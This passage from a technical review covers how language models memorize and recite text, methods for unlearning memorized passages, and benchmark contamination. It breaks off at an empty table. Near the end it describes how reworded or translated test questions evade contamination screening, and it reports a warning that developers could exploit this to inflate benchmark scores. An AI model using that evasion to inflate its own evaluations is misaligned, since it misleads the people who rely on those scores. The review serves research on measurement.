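The sentences that Chang and colleagues injected pass this test automatically. The model that recites a sentence differs from the original only in the weights of the chosen neurons, so copying those weights into the original reproduces the reciting model. A language model can therefore hold a sentence in a small, known set of weights, with help from the rest of the network, if researchers train only those weights. Ordinary training adjusts all the weights for every text and does not keep the changes for different texts separate.

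## Cues and errors in people and in models

Psychologists can't read a memorized text out of a person's brain, so they study how the person recalls it. They look at where in the text the person can start, which prompts help, and what kinds of mistakes the person makes. Researchers can ask the same questions about a language model without finding the weights involved.

### Where a recital can start

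In Rubin's 1977 study of famous passages, American undergraduates recalled the beginnings best, and fifth and sixth graders did much the same. The students recalled more when given function words (such as "the" and "of"), first letters or music as prompts, and the beginnings then had less of an advantage. The students must have remembered some later lines that they could not recall without prompts.

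Benzon (2023), in *Entry points into the memory stream*, tested ChatGPT's memory of the Gettysburg Address with twelve fragments, each in a new session. ChatGPT named the speech for all four fragments that began a sentence, but it wrongly called two of them the opening. It also recognized three of the four fragments that were complete phrases from inside a sentence, but for two of those three it quoted the famous ending, which did not contain the fragment. For the fourth, "to dedicate a portion of that field", it suggested uses for a field, such as a community garden.

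The last four fragments cut across phrases, and ChatGPT recognized none of them unaided. When Benzon added, for three of them, that the words came from "a very well-known speech", ChatGPT named the Address each time. Given this hint with "fought here have thus", it quoted the speech from "Four score" until it reached the fragment, well over half of the text. This resembles the running start that Rubin's ballad singers need.

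The test was informal, with one attempt per fragment on a model that is long out of date. The fragments that cut across phrases were also among the shortest, at three or four words. The hint that the words came from a very well-known speech may have been enough by itself, since the Address is an obvious guess, and Benzon did not try the hint with words from elsewhere. Failing to recognize a fragment is also different from being unable to continue it. Given "But, in a larger sense, we can not dedicate", ChatGPT recited the rest of the speech, so it could start in the middle.

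In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) tested how recall depends on where in a passage the prompt begins. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on web text mixed with 8,192-token passages from old books, some of which appeared 128 times. Given the first 50 tokens, the largest model recited the next 8,000 without a mistake for 248 of the 500 passages it had seen most often. Recall fell sharply when the prompt began even 64 or 128 tokens into a passage, and longer prompts made up for only part of the loss.

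This result is evidence against reconstruction from meaning, at least in these models. A 500-token prompt from the middle of a passage reveals its subject, style and often its characters, which should be a good basis for rebuilding what follows. The result looks more like recall of a sequence that the model can only start from the beginning.

The models may still have stored more than they could reproduce. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues put 4,000 tokens of unrelated text before each repeated passage during training. Even after 256 repetitions, the models' continuations were no closer to the original than unrelated text would be. Yet when given the correct preceding words, the largest model assigned the correct next token an average probability of about 28%, compared with about 1% for passages that appeared only once in training. The passages were encoded but not retrievable, much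 like the lines Rubin's students could recall only with a prompt.

Models trained on ordinary data depend less on the beginning of a passage. In the 2025 study of books, Llama 3.1 70B could continue *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from almost anywhere. The difference probably arises because copies and quotations of a famous book start in many different places, whereas Xu and colleagues' passages always started at the same word.

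An experiment by Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Memorization*, supports this explanation. They trained GPT-2 large, an older OpenAI model, on several hundred Wikipedia paragraphs until it could recite most of them from their titles. When they asked for a sentence by number, it got only 34.5% exactly right, mostly first sentences. When it recited the whole paragraph first, it got 98.5% right. If training had included versions of the paragraphs with the sentences in random order, it got 97% right without reciting first. Its need to recite from the beginning therefore came largely from always having seen the sentences in the same order.

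People would find this task hard too. Few people who know the Gettysburg Address by heart could give its sixth sentence without counting, and the Hafiz were better at continuing a passage of the Qur'an than at naming its chapter and verse.

Similar patterns of recall in people and models can have different causes, so a shared pattern is not enough to infer a shared mechanism. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, gave the open model GPT-J lists of facts such as "Paul has a guitar" and tested it on them. Like people who learn a list of words, it did best on the first and last items. Janik argues that the model learned this pattern from the way people write, and that it does not follow automatically from the model's design. The facts were in the prompt, so the experiment does not show how models recall their training data.

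### What sets a recital off

Stoehr and colleagues tested which words in a prompt affect recitation by GPT-Neo 125M. They replaced one token of a 50-token prefix with a random one, let the model continue, and repeated this for every token in the prefix. In a newsletter sign-up form, replacing the word "email" made the model recite 45 fewer of 50 tokens correctly, although the word came about 20 tokens before the continuation. A few distinctive words often had this kind of effect, even early in the prefix.

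The measure exaggerates the damage, however, because it counts only the tokens before the first mistake. Another sign-up form should have continued with "three actions in your inbox every week". After a change to the prefix, the model wrote "03 in your inbox every week" and then continued with the original text. It scored zero, although its only mistake was at the start.

Memorized passages were also harder to disrupt, on average, than unmemorized ones. This makes sense if a memorized passage has one continuation far more probable than any other. An ordinary passage has several that are about equally likely, so a small change can switch the model from one to another.

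A difference between the tasks may explain why distinctive words were important for GPT-Neo, while Rubin found that function words help people. Rubin's students presumably knew which passage they were trying to recall, so a prompt only had to help them find the next words. GPT-Neo also had to identify the passage from the prompt, and a rare word is much better for that than "the" or "of". Benzon's hint may also have helped ChatGPT identify the passage, since "Fought here have thus" consists of common words that could come from many texts.

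Text before the prefix matters less. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 50,000 web passages. The models received each prefix alone, after a document on a related subject, and after an unrelated document. A passage passed if the model gave the next 32 tokens an average probability above about 0.61. This threshold is lenient, because a passage could pass even if the model had only about a one in nine million chance of sampling all 32 tokens.

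Of the passages that passed at least once, the largest group passed under all three conditions, and this group grew as the prefixes got longer. Nearly all the passages whose result changed were close to the threshold. The extra document more often pushed a passage below the threshold than above it.

Even related documents often made recall less likely, although a reminder of the subject should help someone rebuilding a text from its meaning. This suggests that the wording of the prefix is a stronger cue than its subject. The evidence is limited because the documents came only from Wikipedia, biomedical abstracts and a question-and-answer site, so even the closest match may have had little to do with the passage. Some passages may also have passed because they were easy to predict, and would pass whatever came before them.

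The extra document also moved the prefix later in the model's input, and the model still reproduced strongly memorized passages. The sensitivity to position that Xu and colleagues found may therefore depend on training a model on passages that always appear in the same place.

### What the mistakes look like

The errors in the Beatles study usually suited the song, which suggests reconstruction. JB more often left words out, which looks more like a broken chain. To see which kind of mistake models make, researchers need to look at nearly correct recitals, which the usual test counts as failures.

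*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* counts near-verbatim continuations as well as exact ones. It gives a model 50 tokens of a text and accepts any continuation that can be turned into the text's next 50 tokens by adding, removing or replacing at most five tokens. There are far too many such continuations to add up all their probabilities, so the method extends the prompt one token at a time, keeps only the 20 most probable versions at each step, and adds up the probabilities of the acceptable results. A sequence counts as extractable if the total is at least one in a thousand. The true total may be higher, since the search can miss some acceptable continuations.

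The researchers tested Llama 2, a family of models from 2023, on 13,390 overlapping sequences from *The Great Gatsby*:

| Model | Extractable with exact wording | Extractable with up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.2% | 1.8% (240 sequences) |
| Llama 2 13B | 2.4% | 4.0% (535 sequences) |
| Llama 2 70B | 20.3% | 32.3% (4,324 sequences) |

For the largest model, 1,606 sequences were extractable only when the researchers allowed edits. None of the models produced a match for any of 10,457 sequences from a book published in 2025, so lucky guesses do not explain the results.

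The mistakes in the published examples are small. Where the researchers' copy of *The Great Gatsby* has the misprint "whe Daisy tumbled short of his dreams", Llama 2 70B writes "when". Elsewhere it leaves out a space after a dash. It also changes "honey-comb" to "honeycomb" in *Winnie the Pooh* and alters some commas in a passage from a Joseph Addison essay quoted in Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*.

These mistakes preserve the sense and grammar, as human reconstructions do, and the model returns immediately to the original wording. But people often change the words when they reconstruct a text, while the model in these examples changes only the spelling or punctuation.

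The changes may also come from exact recall of a different edition rather than from reconstruction. Other editions of *The Great Gatsby* print "when", and Addison's essay exists in many versions. The researchers suggest that training on several editions could explain such differences. The method also excludes any continuation that needs more than five edits, such as one that stopped matching the source after ten tokens. The study therefore shows what nearly correct recitals look like, but does not measure how often recitals fail badly.

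ChatGPT made mistakes more like a person's when Benzon tested it. Lincoln said "we can not consecrate—we can not hallow—this ground", but ChatGPT began its recital with "Nor consecrate, nor hallow this ground". In another reply it left "rather" out of "It is for us the living, rather, to be dedicated here". Both versions are good English and close to Lincoln's meaning. They could be reconstructions or copies of misquotations in the training data.

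A sensible mistake can prove little, because models also produce sensible text when recitation fails completely. After Stoehr and colleagues changed the prefixes, most of GPT-Neo's new continuations were still grammatical and made sense. For example, one newsletter form continued with a plausible description of the newsletter. Others were garbled, including a baseball trademark notice that began to mention "the Koehlers" and ended with Yamaha.

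Xu and colleagues' models sometimes got stuck in loops. With a prompt from far into a passage, the smallest model wrote sentence after sentence with the same opening words, which included "were the first to". For passages it had seen only once, 23% of the tokens in its output were distinct, compared with about 54% in the originals. People don't usually fail this way. The researchers see a link between looping and failed recall, but they used only greedy decoding, and sampling might have produced fewer loops.

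The models trained with unrelated text before each passage avoided most of this repetition. One passage describes an arrival at Nachvak, in Labrador, and meetings with the Inuit there. The model's continuation also describes an arrival and meetings with the Inuit, but gives a different date, and one version mentions drift ice where the other mentions whales. The prompt included 500 tokens of the account, so a competent model could continue it plausibly without having seen the rest. If a person wrote the same continuation, we might take it for a reconstruction of a half-remembered story.

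Sensible mistakes are weaker evidence of reconstruction in models than in people. A person who has learned a text by rote and forgets the next word may stop or leave a gap, but a model in these tests has to produce a token at every step, so when it can't recall the next word, it will usually write something that fits. As an invented example, suppose people make sensible mistakes 90% of the time when they reconstruct a text and 30% of the time when they have learned it by rote. A sensible mistake is then three times as likely under reconstruction. If the figures for a model were 95% and 90%, a sensible mistake would be almost useless for telling reconstruction from rote recall.

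Gaps are a poor guide to how a model recalls text, because a model can skip a phrase but can't pause mid-recall as a person can. Shuffling a passage removes the help of grammar, but then you can't tell from the model's mistakes whether it would have used grammar to fill a gap in ordinary prose.

A better test would adapt Brewer and Hay's idea of giving some people a text with "drunk" where its style calls for "intoxicated". Researchers could write new passages with a few unexpected words and train one model on them many times, making sure its training data contains no other versions. A control model would show which words are more natural. If the trained model recited the rest correctly but replaced the unexpected words with the control model's choices, it would be using general knowledge to fill in what it had not retained. If it reproduced the unexpected words as reliably as the others,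 it must have stored at least the unexpected ones.

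## Removing a memorized text from a model

If a model recites a text it shouldn't, its developer can delete the text from the training data and train a new model, but doing this for every complaint would be far too expensive. Researchers have therefore worked on unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the text. Much of the interest in unlearning comes from law. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but whether this right extends to models trained on the data is still unsettled.

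Whether unlearning works depends on what it is supposed to achieve. There are three possible goals:

- **Suppression:** The model no longer outputs the text.
- **Erasure:** The weights no longer hold information about the text.
- **Retrain equivalence:** The model behaves like one trained from scratch without the text.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warns that removing information from a model and keeping it out of the model's output are not interchangeable goals. A filter that blocks a phone number leaves the weights unchanged. A model retrained without the number could still produce it, having learned the format from other phone numbers. Retrained models can also complete some longer texts that they never saw in full.

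Suppressing a memorized text is much easier than erasing it, because one wrong token is enough to prevent verbatim recall. Suppose a model has learned 100 bits about a passage, and an edit lowers the probability of one correct token from 0.9 to 0.4 and raises that of a wrong token to 0.5. Greedy decoding now picks the wrong token, so the passage no longer counts as extractable, but the model has lost only log₂(0.9/0.4), or about 1.2, of those bits.

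### What each view of recall predicts

If the strongest storage view is correct, setting the weights that hold a text to zero should stop the model from reciting it under any prompt, make it unrecoverable, and leave the rest of the model close to what it would have been if trained without the text. A text that is encoded but not confined to particular weights would be harder to erase without damaging the rest of the model.

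On the reconstruction view, it should be fairly easy to stop a model from reciting a text in response to one particular prompt, but other prompts should bring the text back, because many prompts can put the model into a similar internal state. Huang and colleagues also expect erasure to damage the model, but this should happen only if the specifics learned from the text share weights with other knowledge.

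If recall is a mixture of stored text and reconstruction, the amount that unlearning has to erase depends on the text. A model that can count will continue a numbered list even after perfect unlearning, so there is almost nothing to erase. For a random string, nearly all of the recall has to be erased. Most prose is in between, and a model equivalent to one retrained without the text should still predict the words that a control model can predict.

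### The main methods

The simplest method, gradient ascent, is ordinary training in reverse. It moves the weights in the direction that increases the loss on the text:

new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the loss on the text

Each step of gradient ascent makes the text less probable, but the rule doesn't protect the model's other abilities or determine when to stop. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, used it on Pythia-70M, a very small model. The tokens of the memorized texts became about 10²⁷ times less probable on average, and the model's perplexity on other text rose from 191 to 10,198. Picking at random from the model's roughly 50,000 tokens would give each a probability of one in 50,000, so the memorized tokens had become far less probable than chance. Gradient ascent had therefore trained the model to avoid the texts rather than just removing what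 it had learned of them. This suppresses the texts but is very far from retrain equivalence.

Researchers can limit the damage from removing a text in two ways. They can penalize the model for changing its predictions on other passages, and they can train only a few weights, which is known as sparse fine-tuning. Stoehr and colleagues did both with GPT-Neo. They also tried to overwrite memorized passages with what the model had written after they changed a word of the prompt. Overwriting the passages was harder than making them less likely.

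Pruning, which Chang and colleagues used to test their search methods, switches off the neurons that contribute most to recalling a passage. It requires no retraining, but it also removes what those neurons contribute to other texts.

### Different prompts bring texts back

Huang and colleagues tested all three methods on GPT-Neo 125M, using passages that the model could reproduce verbatim. Each passage had a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation. Gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning ran for ten steps, and pruning removed 0.1% of the neurons.

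They then tried about 1,000 altered prompts for each passage. Some started later in the passage, and some ran up to 20 tokens into the continuation. In others, they replaced one word with a similar one that ChatGPT had suggested. The table shows how many tokens the model got right, on average, with the original prompt and with the best altered prompt of each kind:

| Method | Original prompt | Different start or end | Similar word |
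|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

The altered prompts typically extracted 10 to 15 more tokens. For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of passages that the model reproduced in full rose from 22% to 56%. Pruning withstood the altered prompts better, but the pruned model often answered them with repetitive text.

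One of the passages is a notice from California's courts about unpublished opinions. After gradient ascent, the model went wrong partway through and wrote "rule 8. coli". But when the prompt included the next few words, up to "rule 8.11", the model completed the notice correctly. It also produced the whole continuation when "stay" replaced "NOT TO BE" at the start of the prompt, even though "stay" makes little sense there.

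Some of the extra tokens may come from having a thousand attempts instead of one. Training also lasted only ten steps, and 22% of the passages were still fully recoverable from their original prompts, so a longer run might have suppressed more but damaged the model more. But luck can't explain why the model recited more than half of the passages in full. For those passages, the methods had blocked one way of eliciting the text but left it encoded in the model.

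Huang and colleagues see these results as support for their view that abstract internal states trigger recitation. The storage view can explain them equally well, since a stored text would also survive an edit that disabled only one of its cues. One example fits storage better. The continuation was 56 characters of a hash, a random-looking code computed from data, which the model must have learned by rote. After gradient ascent, the original prompt produced a wrong code, but dropping the prompt's first five characters brought back all 56. The wrong code also contained 21 consecutive characters of the right one, which a test that stops counting at the first mistake would miss.

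### Cutting out individual weights

A neuron has thousands of weights, so removing individual weights can be more precise than removing whole neurons. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of removing weights and introduced Balanced Subnet, which learns which weights to switch off, with a penalty for choosing weights that also matter for other text. Merullo and colleagues later compared Balanced Subnet with their curvature edit.

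The penalty kept perplexity much lower. In Pythia-6.9B, Balanced Subnet reduced the share of test sequences that the model recited from 89.3% to 6.5%, while perplexity rose from 19.5 to 22.7. The same method without the penalty reduced the share further, to 3.2%, but perplexity rose to 29.4. In Pythia-2.8B, Balanced Subnet reduced the share from 53.5% to 9.1%, and perplexity rose by about one point.

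This is some of the best evidence that recitation and general ability are partly separate, and it is hard to explain under the strict reconstruction view. It is weaker evidence that the removed weights stored the texts. Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that the method removes memorized information "rapidly and precisely", but they measured exact recitation under greedy decoding, which can fail after a small loss of information.

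### Changing what a neuron adds

In June 2026, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, proposed changing neurons instead of removing them. An MLP layer's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons:

output = *a*₁**v**₁ + *a*₂**v**₂ + *a*₃**v**₃ + …

Here *a* is how active a neuron is, and **v** is its output vector, a fixed list of numbers that raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. Pruning sets *a* to zero. Output vector editing leaves *a* alone and changes **v**:

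1. For each suitable word in the continuation, the method finds the MLP layers, and the neurons within them, that push most strongly toward that word.
2. It calculates new output vectors that would lower the word's score while changing the scores of all other tokens as little as possible.
3. It edits the neurons for the word where it expects the most suppression for the size of the change, then repeats the process until it has made a set number of updates.

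Hakimi and colleagues tested this on 634 passages that OLMo-7B could reproduce at least approximately, each with a 20-token continuation. They edited the model for one passage at a time and restored it before the next. A passage counted as recovered if any of 21 outputs came close to the original, with greedy decoding, sampling and beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once. They compared the method with REVS, an earlier one that also edits output vectors. The last column of the table shows how often an edit disrupted the same words in other contexts, where the original model had predicted them correctly:

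| Method | Updates per passage | Recovered, greedy decoding | Recovered, 21 outputs | Same words disrupted elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector editing, at most 5 updates | 5 | 14.51% | 24.45% | 19.31% |
| Vector editing, at most 20 updates | 19 | 1.10% | 2.05% | 53.34% |
| REVS | 376 | 12.62% | 32.02% | 4.06% |

The new method suppressed more passages with five updates than REVS did with about 75 times as many. But REVS left fewer passages recoverable in three other models, OLMo-1B, SmolLM-360M and Llama 2 7B.

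A single edit with five updates changed scores on broad tests of reading and reasoning by less than 0.4 percentage points. But the same edit disrupted nearly a fifth of the other contexts that needed the same words. This suggests that the edited neurons promote those words in many texts besides the memorized one, which favors reconstruction, at least for the last step of choosing a word.

The damage also accumulates. When Hakimi and colleagues left the edits for 50 passages in place, OLMo-7B's perplexity rose by 1.3 from 16.6. After 100 passages, the average rise was 53, with a range of 1.5 to 108 depending on the order of the edits. A novel of 100,000 tokens contains 5,000 passages of 20 tokens, so this method could not remove a whole book.

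All 21 outputs started from the original prompt. An edit that blocks one word in the middle of a sentence could leave the rest of the passage intact, and a prompt that began just after that word might still get the model to produce the rest. Hakimi and colleagues do not claim to have removed the underlying information.

### Switching off attention heads

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, from October 2026, reports that turning off many of a model's attention heads can make it much worse at reciting memorized text without making it worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers gave every head an on/off switch and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising perplexity on Wikipedia articles. They did not change the model's weights or use any memorized text to choose the heads.

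| Model | Heads switched off | Sequences recited, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 → 473 | 10.08 → 9.16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 → 2,875 | 7.56 → 7.32 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 → 3,500 | 6.90 → 6.73 |

Perplexity probably fell because the researchers had tuned the switches on the same kind of article. They did not test factual recall, which got worse when Merullo and colleagues used the curvature edit to stop recitation.

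Switching off the same number of heads at random reduced recitation about as much. In GPT-2 XL, the model still recited 330 sequences, but its perplexity rose to 147. The chosen heads are therefore special because ordinary prediction can do without them, not because recitation needs them. Recitation seems to need many heads working together, regardless of which ones. A different set of heads, chosen with another benchmark, also reduced recitation substantially, so no single set is likely to hold the texts.

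The model's confidence helps explain this. In Pythia-2.8B, the top token in a memorized sequence was typically about 6,600 times as probable as the runner-up before pruning, and about 37 times as probable afterward. For other text, the ratio barely changed, from about 7.5 to 6.4. A ratio of 37 is still large, but it is an average, and the model has to get every token right to recite a sequence.

The researchers call the method mitigation and not unlearning, because anyone who switches the heads back on has the original model again.

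### Whether the information is gone

Researchers need to look inside a model as well as at its output to judge whether a text has been erased. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal states before and after unlearning. The states were almost the same through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in the later ones. The paper concludes that unlearning mainly changes how the model turns its knowledge into output. The similar states show that the method left most of the network's processing nearly unchanged, but they do not prove that the knowledge is intact. The experiment also concerned sensitive knowledge rather than long recited passages.

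Rupa and Andy looked for traces of memorization with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states. They trained the probe to tell memorized passages from paraphrases, then tested it on a passage left out of its training. In one experiment, they took a small model that had memorized nine invented secrets and trained it to imitate a model that had never been trained on them. The retrained model almost entirely stopped producing the secrets, and its perplexity on other text was as low as that of the model it imitated. Yet the probe still recognized the secrets with 92% accuracy in the retrained model, compared with 66% in the model it imitated.

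This is good evidence that a model can behave like one that never saw a text and still differ from it internally, but it does not show that the wording survives. When Rupa and Andy removed the signal the probe detects from one layer of Pythia-70M, the model kept reciting, so it does not use that signal to recite. Their unlearning results for Pythia-70M are less certain than those for the small model. The probe's accuracy stayed at 93% after gradient ascent, but a similar measure reached that level about one time in twenty when they shuffled the labels.

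Suppressed text can also return after later changes to the model, such as further training on harmless data, according to research that Rupa and Andy cite.

### Matching a retrained model

Retrain equivalence, where the model ends up like one retrained without the text, is even harder to achieve. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that gradient ascent and similar methods cannot guarantee it if they use only the text to be forgotten, because the result depends on the order of training. Two models that learn the same datasets in different orders end up with different weights. Unlearning the same text by the same rule should make both like the retrained model, but gradient ascent drives them further apart.

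A model with a single weight *w* shows why. Suppose its loss on the text is (*w* − *y*)², where *y* is the value it learned from the text. Each step of gradient ascent adds 2*s*(*w* − *y*) to the weight, where *s* is the step size, so the distance between the two models' weights grows by a factor of 1 + 2*s* per step. If *s* is 0.05, the factor is 1.1, and after 50 steps the models are about 117 times as far apart as at the start. They can't both be close to the same target. Giving each model its own target, retrained in the matching order, would not help for long, because the targets stay fixed while the models keep moving apart.

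Yu and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear models. They also observed it in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, which they trained on four datasets in different orders. After identical unlearning, the models' accuracy on school mathematics changed by amounts that differed by more than 20 percentage points, depending on the training order. Unlearning was usually slowest when the model had learned the unwanted material last.

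The material was a set of safety responses, such as refusals, rather than recited text. The proof also doesn't cover methods, such as Balanced Subnet, that use other training data to protect the model. But the proof applies whether a model stores its texts or reconstructs them, so failure to match a retrained model is not evidence for either view.

### Confining memories to chosen neurons

If ordinary training mixes memorized text with everything else, a different kind of training might keep the two apart. *Memorization Sinks* first describes an obvious approach that failed. The researchers divided the neurons in each MLP layer into two groups, one that learned only from repeated texts and one that learned only from the rest. The model was worse than an ordinary one because most of its neurons had learned nothing from the repeated texts. Removing the first group also did more harm the longer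 the model trained, because those neurons had been active all along and the others had adjusted to them.

The design that worked lets most neurons learn from every text. In the small-scale version, 70% of the neurons in each MLP layer are always on, and the other 30% form a pool. Each text has an identifier that determines which 30% of the pool is on when the model trains on it, so a repeated text always gets the same neurons. Training on other texts tends to overwrite whatever the shared neurons memorize about that text. Its pool neurons are off most of the time, so what they learn lasts longer. After training, the researchers switch off the whole pool.

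The researchers trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on web text, with some children's stories repeated. An ordinary model's loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. With the new design, switching off the pool closed at least half of this gap, and the model predicted new text about as well as an ordinary model. The researchers measured loss, not whether the models could recite the stories, and they did not test whether clever prompts could still extract them. The method also requires identifying repeated texts during training. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions had wrong identifiers, but much less well at 50%.

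Small changes to the design can make it fail. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried an earlier method that also reserves weights for individual examples and drops those weights after training. Their small language models stopped reciting memorized text but could no longer predict ordinary text at all.

*Memorization Sinks* shows that a language model can store much of what it memorizes separately from its general abilities. Ordinary models may not do this, because nothing in ordinary training protects a set of neurons for each text. Removing stories from an ordinary model damaged it, which suggests that ordinary training mixes memorized text with general abilities. Better methods might still have separated them, as Balanced Subnet partly did in Pythia.

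The failed attempt matters more for the storage view. The researchers had chosen which neurons would learn from the repeated texts, yet removing those neurons still damaged the model. Even if someone found the weights that hold a novel in an ordinary model, deleting them might not produce the same model as training without the novel.

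## What recitation shows about training data and benchmark scores

If a model completes a long, distinctive passage word for word, the obvious explanation is that its developer trained it on that passage. Researchers often have to rely on this inference, because many developers keep their training data secret. In their 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues treat extraction from such models as evidence that the extracted sequences were in the training data, but not that whole books were.

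Inferring training data from recitation also matters for benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to compare models. If the training data included the questions or answers, which researchers call contamination, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability.

### Deleting completed texts and training again

In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested whether a model's ability to complete a text shows that it was trained on that text. They deleted the texts that models completed and retrained the models from scratch. They started with four models built like GPT-2 and trained on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and kept the cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. The smallest model did this for 76,648 sequences and the largest for 175,813.

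They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training data and trained a new model of the same size. In stricter versions of the experiment, they also deleted any stretch of text that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with a completed sequence. The table shows what share of the sequences the new models still completed:

| Parameters | Exact 50-token copies deleted | Shared runs of 20 deleted | Shared runs of 10 deleted | Shared runs of 5 deleted |
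|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 million | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 774 million | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

Many sequences survived the first deletion because other versions of them were still in the data. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution survived, for example, because a search for exact matches missed a copy with no comma after "In all criminal prosecutions" and a lowercase *s* in "State". Other sequences came from web templates, such as a genealogy site's questions, repeated for every surname. The sequences that survived the strictest deletion were mainly alphabets, multiplication tables and other patterned text.

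Liu and colleagues searched the original training data for near-duplicates of six surviving sequences and found some for all six. They report no completion that looked like a creative guess. But the search was small because it was resource-intensive, and it did not cover any sequence that survived the strictest deletion. They also counted a text as a near-duplicate if fewer than 20 edits separated it from the 50-token original. By that measure, a numbered list of articles was a near-duplicate of a numbered list of problems from a mathematics contest.

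The 40% figure is too high an estimate of how often a model can produce a text it has never seen, because near-copies remained in the training data. The 1% figure may be too low, because deleting every shared run of five tokens removed about 31% of that data. Much of what was removed must have been ordinary English that happened to share a common phrase with one of the sequences, and a model needs such text to learn what usually comes next.

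The sequences also came from the tops of web pages, where titles and templates are common, so the percentages may not apply to novels. The paper's results for 100-token sequences match those for 50-token sequences to the last digit, probably because of a copying mistake.

### Why both sides claim the result

The new models completed texts whose exact wording was no longer in their data. People who doubt that completing a text proves a model was trained on it can cite this result. A developer could search the data for such a text, find no match and truthfully report that it was absent.

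In their 2026 paper on extraction, Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate is training data too, since a model trained on it has been trained on the content. They count a text as unseen only if the training data contains nothing within a chosen number of edits of it. By this standard, many of the surviving sequences were in the training data, and the experiment confirms that models mostly complete text they were trained on.

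Much of this disagreement is about what "trained on" means, which depends on why someone is asking. If the question is whether a model learned the wording of the Sixth Amendment from its training data, a copy with a missing comma counts as much as the original. But a court may need to know whether a company copied a particular e-book. The model's ability to complete a passage from the book can't settle that, because it could have learned the passage from quotations on websites.

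The experiment also does not show whether the model stored the text or reconstructed it. Storage explains why most completions disappeared once the near-copies and fragments were gone, while reconstruction explains how a model could produce the exact wording from versions that each differed from it.

Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can learn to complete a text from altered copies alone, even if no copy shares a long run of tokens with the original. The completion still reflects the training data, because the altered copies together carry most of the information in the text. But a search for long matching runs would miss these copies, and Liu and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could use this to raise benchmark scores.

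### How developers screen for test questions

For years, developers have searched their training data for benchmark questions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, compared the model's score on each full benchmark with its score on the questions that did not overlap with the training data. On Winograd, a test of what pronouns refer to, the search flagged 45% of the examples, and the model scored 2.6% lower on the rest than on the full set. Several benchmarks made from Wikipedia were almost entirely in the training data.

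*Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a typical search. It takes a 50-character stretch starting at each word of the question and looks for it in the training data:

overlap = stretches found in the training data ÷ all stretches in the question

A question is "clean" if its overlap with the training data is below 20%, "suspicious" if it is at least 20% but below 80%, and "dirty" if it is 80% or above. For example, if 34 of 40 stretches of a question's text appear in the data, the overlap is 85% and the question is "dirty".

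Changing a few words is enough to defeat this kind of search. Suppose a benchmark contains the question "Tom has 12 apples and gives 5 of them to his sister. How many apples does he have left?" A web page might word it as "After handing five of a dozen apples to his sister, how many does Tom still have?" The problem is the same, but ignoring punctuation and capitalization, the longest run they share is only the five words "to his sister how many".

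*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search of the training data for runs of eight consecutive words or tokens shared with benchmark questions. The developers removed documents that overlapped heavily. By this standard, only 0.026% of documents were contaminated even in the worst affected part of the data. The report states that the search cannot find questions that have been paraphrased or translated. The low figure therefore shows that few documents copied the questions closely, but more could contain the same problems in different wording or another language.

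*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) had already shown that this gap matters. The researchers made simple changes to test questions, and existing searches missed the changed versions. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on those versions scored very high on the original questions.

### How much reworded questions raise scores

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded test questions in the data used to train Olmo 3. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the much larger collection from the first stage. A program picked out the training examples closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model judged whether solving each one would be enough to solve the question.

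They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. They then tried the screening methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team had described, along with some standard alternatives. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the pairs for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

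The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the matching training example does this in a different way. This is a common exercise, and a programmer who had practiced it before the test would not be cheating. Any good training set will contain problems equivalent to those in a benchmark that tests standard skills.

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 further on exact or reworded copies of one half, then tested it on both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Where the researchers tried several kinds of rewording, it shows the one that worked best on the half they had used for training:

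| Benchmark | No extra training | Exact copies: trained half / other half | Reworded copies: trained half / other half |
|---|---|---|---|
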